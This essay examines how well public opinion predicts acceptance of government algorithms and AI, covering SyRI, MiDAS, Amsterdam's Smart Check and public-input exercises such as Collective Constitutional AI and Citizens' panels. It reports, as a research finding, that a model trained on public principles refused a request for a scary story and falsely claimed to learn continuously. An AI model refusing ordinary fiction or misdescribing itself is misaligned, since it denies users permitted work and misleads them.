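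This objection was aimed much more at the algorithm itself than the Australian one was. The claimants didn't need to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Even so, the court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, and it rejected only this secret system. The Dutch parliament has since passed a law that lets partnerships of public bodies share and analyse data, which critics call "Super SyRI".

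### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal is a separate case, though people often confuse it with SyRI. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked later whether they were entitled to it. A risk model scored applications, and staff examined those with high scores. For years, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

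The worst harm came after parents were selected, when officials interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who couldn't prove a small part of the costs had to repay the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, a mother receives €10,000 for a year and can't show that she paid €500 of her own share, so officials demand the full €10,000 rather than €500 or a proportional amount. Officials would have demanded the same amount if a person had picked her file at random, but the model helped decide which parents went through the process.

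The public could hardly have given an informed opinion in advance, because people learned that the model used nationality only after it had been running for years. In any case, support for strict fraud checks would have been a poor predictor of whether people would accept the model, for the same reason as in Australia.

Many parents appealed, but the statistics on their appeals have a different weakness from Robodebt's. For years most appeals failed, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. Counting successful appeals would have made the decisions look sound, when the judges were applying the same harsh rule as the tax authority.

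In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned over the scandal the following month. In the March 2021 election the prime minister's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office. This is a reason not to treat votes as the final measure of acceptance. The state has promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent.

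### MiDAS

From October 2013, Michigan's MiDAS software checked unemployment claimants' information against other records. If it found a conflict, it could stop payments and decide that the claimant had committed fraud. For nearly two years it did this without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data also meant the system often lacked the information it needed to judge a case.

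Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that when the state re-examined some of them, 93% were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal.

The review found almost the same error rate as the appeals, which suggests that people who didn't appeal were wrongly accused about as often as those who did. If innocent people had appealed and guilty people had not, the findings that nobody appealed would have been mostly right, and the review would have found a much lower rate. The comparison is rough, because the review covered only some of the cases and may have included some that people had appealed.

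Many people stayed silent partly because they never had a fair chance to object. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify people accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time. Those who did appeal joined a backlog of all the agency's appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

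In Australia, an official could at least have pointed to the small number of rulings against the scheme. In Michigan, the backlog of appeals was a visible warning, yet the automated findings continued until that August. Michigan voters had re-elected their governor in November 2014, midway through the period. Without an earlier survey of unemployed workers, we cannot use either the appeals or the vote to test what people said in advance.

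The accusations were false, so the case shows little about whether people would accept accurate automated findings of fraud. The lack of human oversight was a separate grievance. A caseworker who had to sign each accusation might have noticed that it had no evidence behind it. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to people who had sued. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still answering auditors' criticism of its fraud decisions and blaming an "aging computer system" for its difficulties.

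### Smart Check

Amsterdam asked people for their views before using Smart Check, an algorithm that assessed applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it scored each application on 15 pieces of data and labelled it as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the label. The city hoped the software would flag fewer honest applicants than its staff did and show less bias.

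In late 2021 the developers presented the algorithm to the city's participation council, up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives who advised on benefits. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's account of the project, the council concluded in March 2022 that the city should stop the project. It thought that using characteristics such as year of birth was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that residents had no democratic control over such algorithms.

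The developers removed variables that might discriminate and took more care to show that they were using data responsibly, but they continued the project. The city tried Smart Check on real applications from April to August 2023. In the city's evaluation, the algorithm seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluators couldn't tell whether it discriminated. An article republished by the Pulitzer Center is harsher and says the city found the system was still not fair and effective. In November 2023 the alderman responsible ended the project because he couldn't rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

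The participation council's objection therefore matched the final decision. This isn't a clean test of a forecast, though, because the council was an adviser and may have helped bring about the outcome it recommended. Politicians also made the final decision. Applicants visited by an investigator probably wouldn't have known whether the algorithm or an employee had picked their file, so even complaints during the pilot would have been little evidence of what applicants thought of Smart Check.

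A survey of speed and accuracy would have missed some of the objections in this case. Respondents would have read that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than staff, and claimants' ratings rise as errors fall. But the participation council objected before the algorithm had made any decisions, and two of its three reasons, personal data and democratic control, would apply even if the algorithm made no mistakes. These may be among the concerns that Dong and colleagues suspect non-claimants don't recognise.

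People can object to an algorithm without preferring that staff decide. Ceylan, whose account appears in a thesis by Kersing (2026) on Dutch welfare, calls case managers "control freaks" and wants citizens to see everything the municipality records about them. Stopping Smart Check did not address that complaint. If the city's evaluation is right, stopping it also left applicants with a method that wrongly flags more of them.

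Amsterdam at least looked for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups more often (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*), and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Smart Check is now an archived entry in Amsterdam's register of algorithms, and the city discontinued the participation council in 2024.

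### Trust in government afterwards

The British survey of claimants and non-claimants asked whether respondents' trust in the government would rise or fall if each program replaced some public servants. The programs people liked least were also the ones they expected to damage their trust most, with correlations of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. Extra errors were more strongly linked to an expected loss of trust than slow decisions were. But respondents answered both questions about each program, which probably made their answers more alike. Predicting that one's trust will fall is also a stated preference.

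National polls taken before and after a scandal would be a weak test. The pandemic began within months of the end of Robodebt and the SyRI ruling, and it affected trust in governments for reasons unrelated to benefits. The people with unlawful Robodebt debts were also too few for a national poll to detect their loss of trust. There were 433,000 of them, about 2% of Australian adults. If all of them had trusted the government before and none did afterwards, the national figure would have fallen by about 2 points, less than the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. Any larger fall would have to come from people who had only read about the scheme.

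A proper test would follow benefit recipients and compare those who got a debt notice with similar people who didn't. It could also record whether they claimed again when they were entitled to, since someone afraid of another debt notice may stop applying, which would look like a saving in the agency's accounts.

Distrust can also spread to systems that have little to do with benefits. Tse (2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*) reports that in November 2026 the Australian treasurer confirmed a pause on the tax office's "nudge" letters about employers' compulsory pension contributions, after press reports compared them to Robodebt. The tax office responded by pointing to the billions it had collected.

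## Examine how public-input exercises on AI are run

Amsterdam asked its participation council about one single-purpose algorithm. A chatbot company's question is broader, because people in many countries use the same program for homework, medical worries and political arguments. The table lists five attempts to gather the public's views on how AI should behave or how governments should steer it.

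| Exercise | Participants | What they did | How organisers combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | 1,002 US adults who followed AI news | Voted on short statements and added their own | Kept statements that both of two opinion groups supported |
| Model Spec input (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Ranked four chatbot answers to each prompt | Looked for conflicts with the company's rules, then drafted changes |
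| Community Forum (Meta, 2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Answered a survey, discussed the topic, answered again | Compared the two sets of answers |
| Global Dialogues (2025) | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries, over seven rounds | Answered questions about AI | Published trends across rounds |
| Belgian citizens' panel (2024) | 60 Belgians, drawn by lot | Met for three weekends | Voted on nine jointly written messages |

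All five exercises collected stated preferences before any system reflected them. Learning whether people accepted the result would have required asking them afterward or observing what they did.

### Voting on rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. Anthropic's employees chose the principles used in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, tried letting members of the public write the list instead.

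A survey firm recruited a sample that matched US adults on age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In pilots without this filter, many people sent in nonsense. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer people discuss a product than have heard of it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most people who would use the chatbot.

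The instructions began "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and told participants that the researchers would use the rules to instruct the chatbot directly. People have more reason to answer truthfully when they think the answer counts, as the referendum studies found. Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website that shows one statement at a time and lets users choose agree, disagree, or pass/unsure. After 30 votes they could add a statement of their own. They could not discuss the statements with each other, and they saw no examples of how a chatbot might follow a rule.

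The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and participants contributed 1,127 more. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, hateful or meaningless entries, and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, which left 275 statements. Some of the deleted entries were real opinions. One would have restricted AI use by people with a criminal record, according to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the results.

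### How the platform finds agreement

The Polis software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into groups. Suppose Ann and Ben want a chatbot to put the common good ahead of individual rights, Cat and Dan want the opposite, and all four want it to tell the truth. Ann and Ben end up in one group and Cat and Dan in the other. Their votes on truthfulness don't help separate them, because all four agree.

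Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, a measure called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

In a hypothetical vote, group A has 200 people and group B has 100. The organisers keep every statement that scores at least 0.723, the cut-off used in the real exercise.

| "The AI should …" | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | Score | Result |
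|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | 95% | 92% | 94% | 0.87 | Kept |
| warn users before upsetting content | 98% | 74% | 90% | 0.73 | Kept |
| refuse to give medical advice | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | Dropped |
| put the common good before individual rights | 80% | 25% | 62% | 0.20 | Dropped |
| put individual liberty before the common good | 30% | 85% | 48% | 0.26 | Dropped |

In the example, the statement about the common good fails despite 62% support, because group A can't pass a statement that most of group B opposes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the exercise as a kind of majority rule.

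The score protects only the groups the software finds, though. Suppose 30 of the 300 voters claim benefits, 20 of them in group A and 10 in group B. If all 30 reject a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. The software would treat claimants as a group only if they voted differently from other people on many statements.

The number of groups also affects whether a statement passes. With two groups, a score of 0.723 is equivalent to 85% agreement in each. If the software had found three groups, 85% agreement in each would have scored only 0.61, and the same statement would have failed.

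### What the public's list contained

The software divided the real participants into two groups, the smaller with roughly a third of them. If people had spread their 38,252 votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have had about 140 votes, some 50 of them from the smaller group. A score near the cut-off would have a margin of error of about ±0.1, so chance probably decided whether some statements got in.

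The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, because they worried that training might fail with a list of a very different length. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Participants did not vote on the merged versions.

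The final list has 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appear in Anthropic's list of 58. The public's list puts more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it encourages good behaviour more often than it forbids bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and concluded that public participation might bridge partisan divides. I think the wording of the statements explains much of the agreement, since hardly anyone would vote against a chatbot being respectful. The researchers had marked eight of their own starting statements as potentially controversial, and only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final list. That list includes a principle about encouraging "the common good between humans" but not the statement that would have put the common good ahead of individual rights. Ofqual's list of aims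 was also easy to agree with.

After the divisive statements are dropped, a chatbot will still have to answer questions in which individual freedom conflicts with the common good. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

### Training a model on the public's principles

In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, a model writes two answers to a prompt and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The researchers trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

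| Test | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions, correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems, correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from paid workers who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer, 500 times for each pair. A gap of 22 points means one model wins about 53% of the comparisons. It is hard to tell which model the workers thought safer, because Huang and colleagues label the harm scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. They call the gap only just significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

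The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories of a stereotype test, including disability. The test asks questions that the given information can't settle and records whether the model falls back on a prejudice. On political opinion polls, the model's answers were 2 to 3 points less like those of every group of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give opinions. People who want an impartial chatbot may well prefer that.

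None of these tests measures how closely a model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for any single principle. The closest evidence comes from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models. One public principle was "Choose the response that is least scary." When a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's list refused, and the other model wrote the story. Participants who disliked the idea of a scary AI were probably thinking of threats rather than fiction.

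Another principle favoured answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the publicly trained model answered that it learned continuously and got smarter with more data. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge was fixed after training. The popular principle led to a false answer even though several others on the same list favour truthfulness. These are single answers, but they show how a rule that people support can produce behaviour they might not approve of.

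The public did not vote on every decision that shaped the models. For example, the team gave less weight to the training data about harm to fix early versions that were too cautious, one of which answered "hey" with an apology for its earlier harmful responses.

The researchers did not ask the participants what they thought of the finished model. The workers who rated it came from a different company's pool and did not know it was meant to reflect the public's wishes, as far as the published method shows. When Anthropic announced the results, Claude still ran on the employees' constitution, and the company did not commit to replacing it.

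### OpenAI asks people to judge answers

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, though the grants did not bind the company. In a separate pilot that June, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project had the US public rank the risks of AI. OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presents the ranking as input for model tests and release criteria.

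OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company later asked for views on its Model Spec, a long document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants read between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec itself. This avoids the problem of the scary story, because people reacted to actual answers instead of a principle. However, OpenAI picked the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject that the company had left out.

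To compare the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model read the document and rank the same answers. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't define that percentage. If it refers to pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50% on average, and 80% means agreement on about five of the six possible pairs of four answers. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so its rankings might match people's even where the Model Spec is vague.

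Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed changes. The automated system could handle more data but missed things, such as participants' wish that the chatbot recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI's staff then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company had said in advance that it was less likely to change its highest-level rules, partly because people who judge one answer at a time don't see what happens at scale. For example, a participant might reasonably approve of one persuasive political message without wanting a system that could send millions of them.

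OpenAI used a model to judge whether participants' written explanations supported the changes the researcher had proposed, and did not show participants the final proposals. The company acknowledges that only asking people directly about each change and its effects would show whether they support it. It still treats such input as part of its process, and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment.

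### Meta's forums

Meta uses deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, and then answer the survey again. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on a forum that asked people what principles should guide how AI chatbots interact with users (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). In October 2024, participants in another forum considered how far AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, should act on their own initiative and adapt to each person (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

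The 2023 sample averages fewer than 400 people per country, so each national percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points. It is also unclear whether the survey taken before the discussion or the one taken after it better predicts what people will accept. Participants know more after hours of discussing chatbots, but ordinary users will encounter the product without that discussion. If support for a feature rises from 50% to 65% during a forum, a company that launches it should expect support closer to 50%, unless it can explain the feature to its users as thoroughly.

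Meta promised to use the results of its community forums on AI, but not to follow them. Its governance director announced in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) that the company was publishing the findings so that others could use them too. Meta says on its website that it shares the findings with teams across the company to inform product and policy decisions. Democracy Technologies quotes a person involved who called the commitment "very real" while the company was still working out how to bring such input into its systems.

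The published figures compare answers given before and after a discussion, and Meta's forums often deal with long-term questions about products that don't exist yet. The figures therefore can't show how users reacted to anything Meta changed because of the forums.

### Global surveys

Since its work with the AI companies, the Collective Intelligence Project has run its own regular survey, the Global Dialogues. Every other month, it asks people what they use AI for, whether they trust it and how it affects their daily lives (Collective Intelligence Project, *2025 Global Dialogues Index*). After seven rounds in 2025, it ran an eighth asking how to share the wealth that AI creates (Collective Intelligence Project, *Built on Shared Knowledge*).

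Regular surveys could show whether trust rises or falls as people get used to AI, which a single survey can't. They are much less useful for judging the reaction to one system in one country. In a reply to a reader, the project says that one round covered 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. If a government introduced an unpopular welfare algorithm between two rounds, the survey could not detect the reaction.

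Anthropic ran a much bigger survey in 2026, with 80,508 people in 159 countries. IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) reports that the company asked what people wanted from AI, whether they were getting it and what they feared. About a third of the hopes concerned having more time, money or mental space. With a sample that size, chance would move a percentage by only about 0.3 points, so any serious error would come from who chose to answer. Participants described their hopes instead of voting on rules, and a hope for more free time reveals little about which decisions someone would let an algorithm make.

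### A citizens' panel in Belgium

Governments more often use citizens' panels, in which a small group drawn by lot studies a subject and writes recommendations. Belgium held one on AI between February and April 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. The Belgian presidency of the EU Council (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the organisers posted 16,200 invitations, half of them to people in less favourable economic circumstances, and that 1,170 people signed up. The organisers chose 60 of these, balanced by region, age, sex and background, and paid each of them €320.

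Even so, only 16% of the panel had left school without an upper secondary qualification, against a target of 22%. The 93% who ignored the letter may also differ from the rest in ways the organisers couldn't balance, such as their interest in politics.

The panel tried out 15 AI applications and questioned experts. Its members chose their own themes, wrote nine messages, and voted on each with the question "Do you agree to put this message in the report". Nearly everyone said yes each time, but someone can agree to include a message without fully supporting it. One member agreed with the content but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

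The panel's trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and its worry about AI fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers attributed this to the way such panels change people's minds. Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed all the sessions, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, however, that the organisers were concerned about how critical the members were at first and changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend to restore the balance. Most of the experts came from universities, consultancies and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. If the choice of speakers caused the rise in trust, a government can infer little from it about how people who also hear from critics would react.

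Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel largely endorsed existing EU policy, which they say technology companies had already influenced. The panel's report is somewhat more critical than their conclusion suggests. Its members wrote that AI monopolies give a few companies too much power, and suggested a tax on robots as one way to pay for retraining. Press Club Brussels also noted a gap between the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI) and the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

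The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, which EU negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. The government had promised only to pass the panel's work on to politicians as inspiration for the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029. At the closing event in May, according to *Citizen's panel on AI issues* by Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs, the prime minister told the panel that it was now "up to us to continue the work". The members had asked for that. They wrote about AI in general, so there was no particular system for anyone to accept or reject afterwards.

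### Assemblies in Switzerland and Ireland

In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a four-day assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. In February 2026 the organisers published the assembly's 20 proposals along with a survey of 734 residents. Having both makes it easier to see how far the members' views differ from those of people who did not attend, wherever the survey and the assembly cover the same questions.

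In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ireland's record is unusually useful for testing whether such assemblies predict how the public votes, because changes to its constitution require a referendum. Voters approved same-sex marriage and abortion after assemblies had backed them, but in 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality. The government had reworded that assembly's proposals, so the vote was an imperfect test of them. An assembly on AI would more likely lead to ordinary legislation, with no referendum to show whether the public agreed.

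## Decide how much weight public input on AI should carry

When a citizens' assembly recommends a law on AI, the government gets evidence of how voters may react to the law. It also gets a reason to pass the law regardless of how they react. A public input exercise can be useful for one of these purposes and nearly useless for the other.

### A forecast and a say

Officials can use public input to predict what people will later think or do, in which case its value depends only on its accuracy. They can also use it to give people a say in the decision. The input then counts even if it predicts nothing, because the people who answered were entitled to influence the decision.

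Even if a city could predict perfectly from old data that 70% of residents would put up with an algorithm, it would not have their permission to use it. Medical consent works the same way. A surgeon's records might show that 95 of every 100 patients are glad they had a certain operation. Those records may predict a patient's later feelings better than the patient can, but the surgeon still has to ask and accept a refusal.

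Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank exercises by how much authority an organisation hands over.

| Level | What the public's decision does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which interprets it as it likes |
| 2 | Takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
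| 3 | Binds the organisation |
| 4 | Binds it, and certain events trigger a new public decision automatically |
| 5 | Also settles when and how the public decides |

They place Collective Constitutional AI, in which Americans voted on rules for Anthropic's chatbot, at level 1, although Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released. Meta's forums are also at level 1. By the same definitions, Ofqual's consultation on exam grades and Amsterdam's request for advice on its welfare algorithm were also at level 1.

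Ofqual also consulted the public late. According to its *Consultation decisions* (2020), the education secretary issued his direction on 31 March, Ofqual's board decided on 1 April to carry out the policy, and the consultation opened on 15 April. By then, respondents could influence how Ofqual calculated grades but had little influence over whether it calculated them.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving the public power over a decision is stronger when the decision helps or harms other people, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Software that checks benefit claims meets all three conditions. A chatbot meets them less clearly because users can switch to another, though switching is harder when the chatbot is built into a phone. When people can't leave a system, officials also depend more on asking for their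 views, because they can learn little from people's behavior.

### The case for discounting the forecast

Someone who thinks officials should give public input little weight as a forecast could argue as follows:

1. What people say about an algorithm in advance often differs from how they respond to it later.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand how large the difference will be, or in which direction.
3. Where words and conduct differ, conduct is the better guide to what people accept.
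4. Officials have something better to go on than people's answers.

People often act differently from how they say they will, but not always. Far fewer French people installed a contact-tracing app than a survey had suggested. But one survey came close to the result of North Scituate's water referendum, and another closely predicted how many members of a German panel would install their country's app. Both accurate surveys described a specific proposal to the people who would have to act on it. The French result is a reason to distrust vague questions about a product that doesn't exist yet, but not all survey questions.

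It is hard to predict how far a survey of overall support will be off, or in which direction. Surveys overstated the use of tracing apps and understated eventual support for Stockholm's congestion charge. A poll can still be useful when the result is lopsided. If an official thinks a poll could be off by 20 points either way, she can conclude from a result of 85% that most people will probably accept the system, but she can conclude very little from 55%. Surveys also rank features more accurately than they measure approval, as the Swiss citizenship votes showed.

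The claim that officials have something better than public input is the weakest of the four. A council that ignores its survey still has to guess how residents will react, and its guess may be worse. Ministers wrongly expected the autumn exams to compensate students who were unhappy with their grades. Ofqual's officials correctly warned of widespread dissatisfaction, but some respondents to their consultation had given the same warning.

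A trial usually predicts acceptance better than an advance survey does. Polls taken late in Stockholm's congestion charge trial came within a few points of the referendum result. Officials who can run a trial should therefore give advance surveys much less weight than officials who can't, such as a regulator that must replace one summer's exams.

### Whether conduct is the better guide

The remaining claim, that conduct is a better guide than words, has some experimental support. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied how well people can tell an AI agent what they want. They analysed the answers of 267 American adults, who each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason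 to write good instructions.

Ellis and Huang gave one agent each person's earlier choices and another agent the written instructions, then counted how often each agent predicted the later choices.

| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices predicted | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 8.5 |
| Written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |

People's earlier choices were better predictors than their instructions, and as few as two choices on the more difficult questions did as well as the instructions. But the advantage was less than half a question in 13. The instructions improved on knowing nothing by 6 points and the choices by 9, so the instructions were about two-thirds as informative. This is a reason to prefer evidence of real choices where it exists, but not to ignore what people say.

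Participants' instructions did worse mainly because people find it hard to describe their preferences. When an AI model wrote instructions based on a person's earlier choices, an agent following them predicted 73% of that person's later choices. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. People asked to write a rule for a chatbot in a public-input exercise face much the same difficulty. Ranking four actual answers, as OpenAI's participants did, is more like choosing between lotteries.

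People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang let each participant pick one of the two agents. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of participants picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance.

The experiment can't settle whether what people do should count for more than what they say, because Ellis and Huang scored both agents against what people did. A smoker might tell a shopping agent never to buy cigarettes but buy them himself whenever he passes a shop. An agent that learned from his purchases would predict his behavior better than one that followed his instructions, but it would serve him worse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that true preferences may be unclear when people give in to temptation or want to look good, though that problem seldom arises with lotteries.

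Some AI models give more weight to instructions than others do. On the questions where the two agents disagreed, Ellis and Huang gave a model both the instructions and the earlier choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49%.

Unlike most people subject to an algorithmic decision, the lottery players were also free to choose. Defenders of surveys can reply that behaviour under compulsion is no better a guide to what people accept than survey answers. It is often a worse one, because survey respondents can say no. For example, Robodebt's records of recovered money would look much the same whether people had accepted their debts or hated them.

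This reply justifies asking people, but not necessarily in advance, since an agency can also survey them after they have received a decision. Some behavior is informative even when people have no choice, because a claimant who sues, for example, spends time and money to do so.

### When some of the supporters lose

Even an accurate survey describes opinion before the system has made anyone worse off. In a hypothetical city, 60% of residents support software that will recalculate every household's local tax discount. The software then cuts the discount for 20% of residents, including 20% of supporters. Three quarters of the supporters who lose money, or 9% of all residents, withdraw their support, so overall support falls to 51%.

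support afterwards = support before × (1 − share who lose × share of losing supporters who withdraw)

= 60% × (1 − 0.20 × 0.75) = 51%

This assumes that the losers were as likely as anyone else to have been supporters. Support would fall to 45% if all 20 had been supporters, because 15 would withdraw, and would stay at 60% if none had been. The city can narrow that range by surveying the households most likely to lose. The calculation also leaves out people who start to support the system once it is running, as many did in Stockholm.

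A 51% majority in a poll may not be enough to keep the scheme, because a poll counts everyone equally however much they have at stake. Suppose the city has 100,000 residents and 20,000 of them lose out. If one loser in 20 complains to a councillor and one in 1,000 of the other residents writes in support, the councillors hear from 1,000 opponents and 80 supporters, even though most residents still back the software.

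An even smaller group can be enough. If only 1% of residents lose out, support falls from 60% to 59.55%, which no ordinary poll would detect. But that 1% is 1,000 people, any of whom could go to court. Deanna Amato's case led the Australian government to concede that her Robodebt debt was unlawful. In Toronto, a plan for a "smart city" district, developed with a sister company of Google, collapsed after three years of opposition from activists, academics, journalists and residents.

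Intense minorities don't always win, or win quickly. Robodebt lasted more than four years. The people it billed received their notices one at a time and often didn't know how many others had been billed. England's A level students got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' estimates, and could demand those estimates instead. A forecast therefore needs to estimate how many people will lose and whether they will know it, be able to find each other, and have someone to appeal to.

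### Five questions to ask about any exercise

An official who receives the results of a public-input exercise can ask:

1. Did the organisers ask the people who will be subject to the system?
2. Was the proposal concrete about who would lose?
3. Did participants believe that their answers counted?
4. Did they know the trade-offs?
5. Did anyone check the result after the system came into use?

The table applies these questions to three exercises.

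| Question | Collective Constitutional AI | Ofqual's consultation | Amsterdam's participation council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked those subject to it | Partly: US adults who followed AI news | Partly: 943 of 12,623 were students in year 11 or above | Mostly: citizens and interest groups who advised on benefits |
| Concrete about losers | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Believed answers counted | Organisers said so, but did not measure belief | Not measured | Not measured |
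| Knew the trade-offs | No | Partly | Partly |
| Checked afterwards | No | Only by events | Partly, in a pilot |

Collective Constitutional AI does worst as a forecast of what people will accept. Participants voted on each rule separately, so they never had to give up one to get another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample does not represent other countries and may not represent the will of the US public. They could not balance it by race because the survey company did not track race. For privacy reasons, they also did not compare the votes of different demographic groups, so their analysis does not show whether, for example, older people disliked a rule on the list.

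The researchers also predict that low polarisation reduces the risk that some groups will reject the principles. They could easily have tested this by showing participants the models' answers. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained why it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. People who voted for an objective chatbot might well have approved of the explanation, but the researchers did not ask them.

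The researchers had promised participants that the rules would instruct the chatbot directly, but only one clause made it into a released model.

Some responses to Ofqual's consultation predicted the public's reaction better than its best-known figure, the 89% who agreed with the aims. That figure covered five aims at once, and some respondents noticed that the aims could conflict. In Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020), one student wanted the aim of making the process easy to explain to rank below fairness, and a group of schools thought that giving students the grades they would have achieved mattered far more than anything else. One interest group warned that a grade that was too low was a greater risk than one that was too high, which is close to what the public concluded in August.

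The question about schools' past results was more concrete, but its wording drew attention away from the students who would lose out. Respondents did have some evidence that Ofqual listened. It had first planned to give grades only to students in year 11 or above, but it included younger students after schools and parents objected, before the consultation opened.

The input from Amsterdam's council deserves the most weight because its members saw the actual algorithm, including the personal data it used, and could name what they objected to. But they could not know that it would later seem to flag fewer honest applicants than staff did, so they could not weigh the full trade-off. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. This supports the council's general concern about discrimination, although its stated example was year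 of birth. The pilot did not show how applicants felt about the system.

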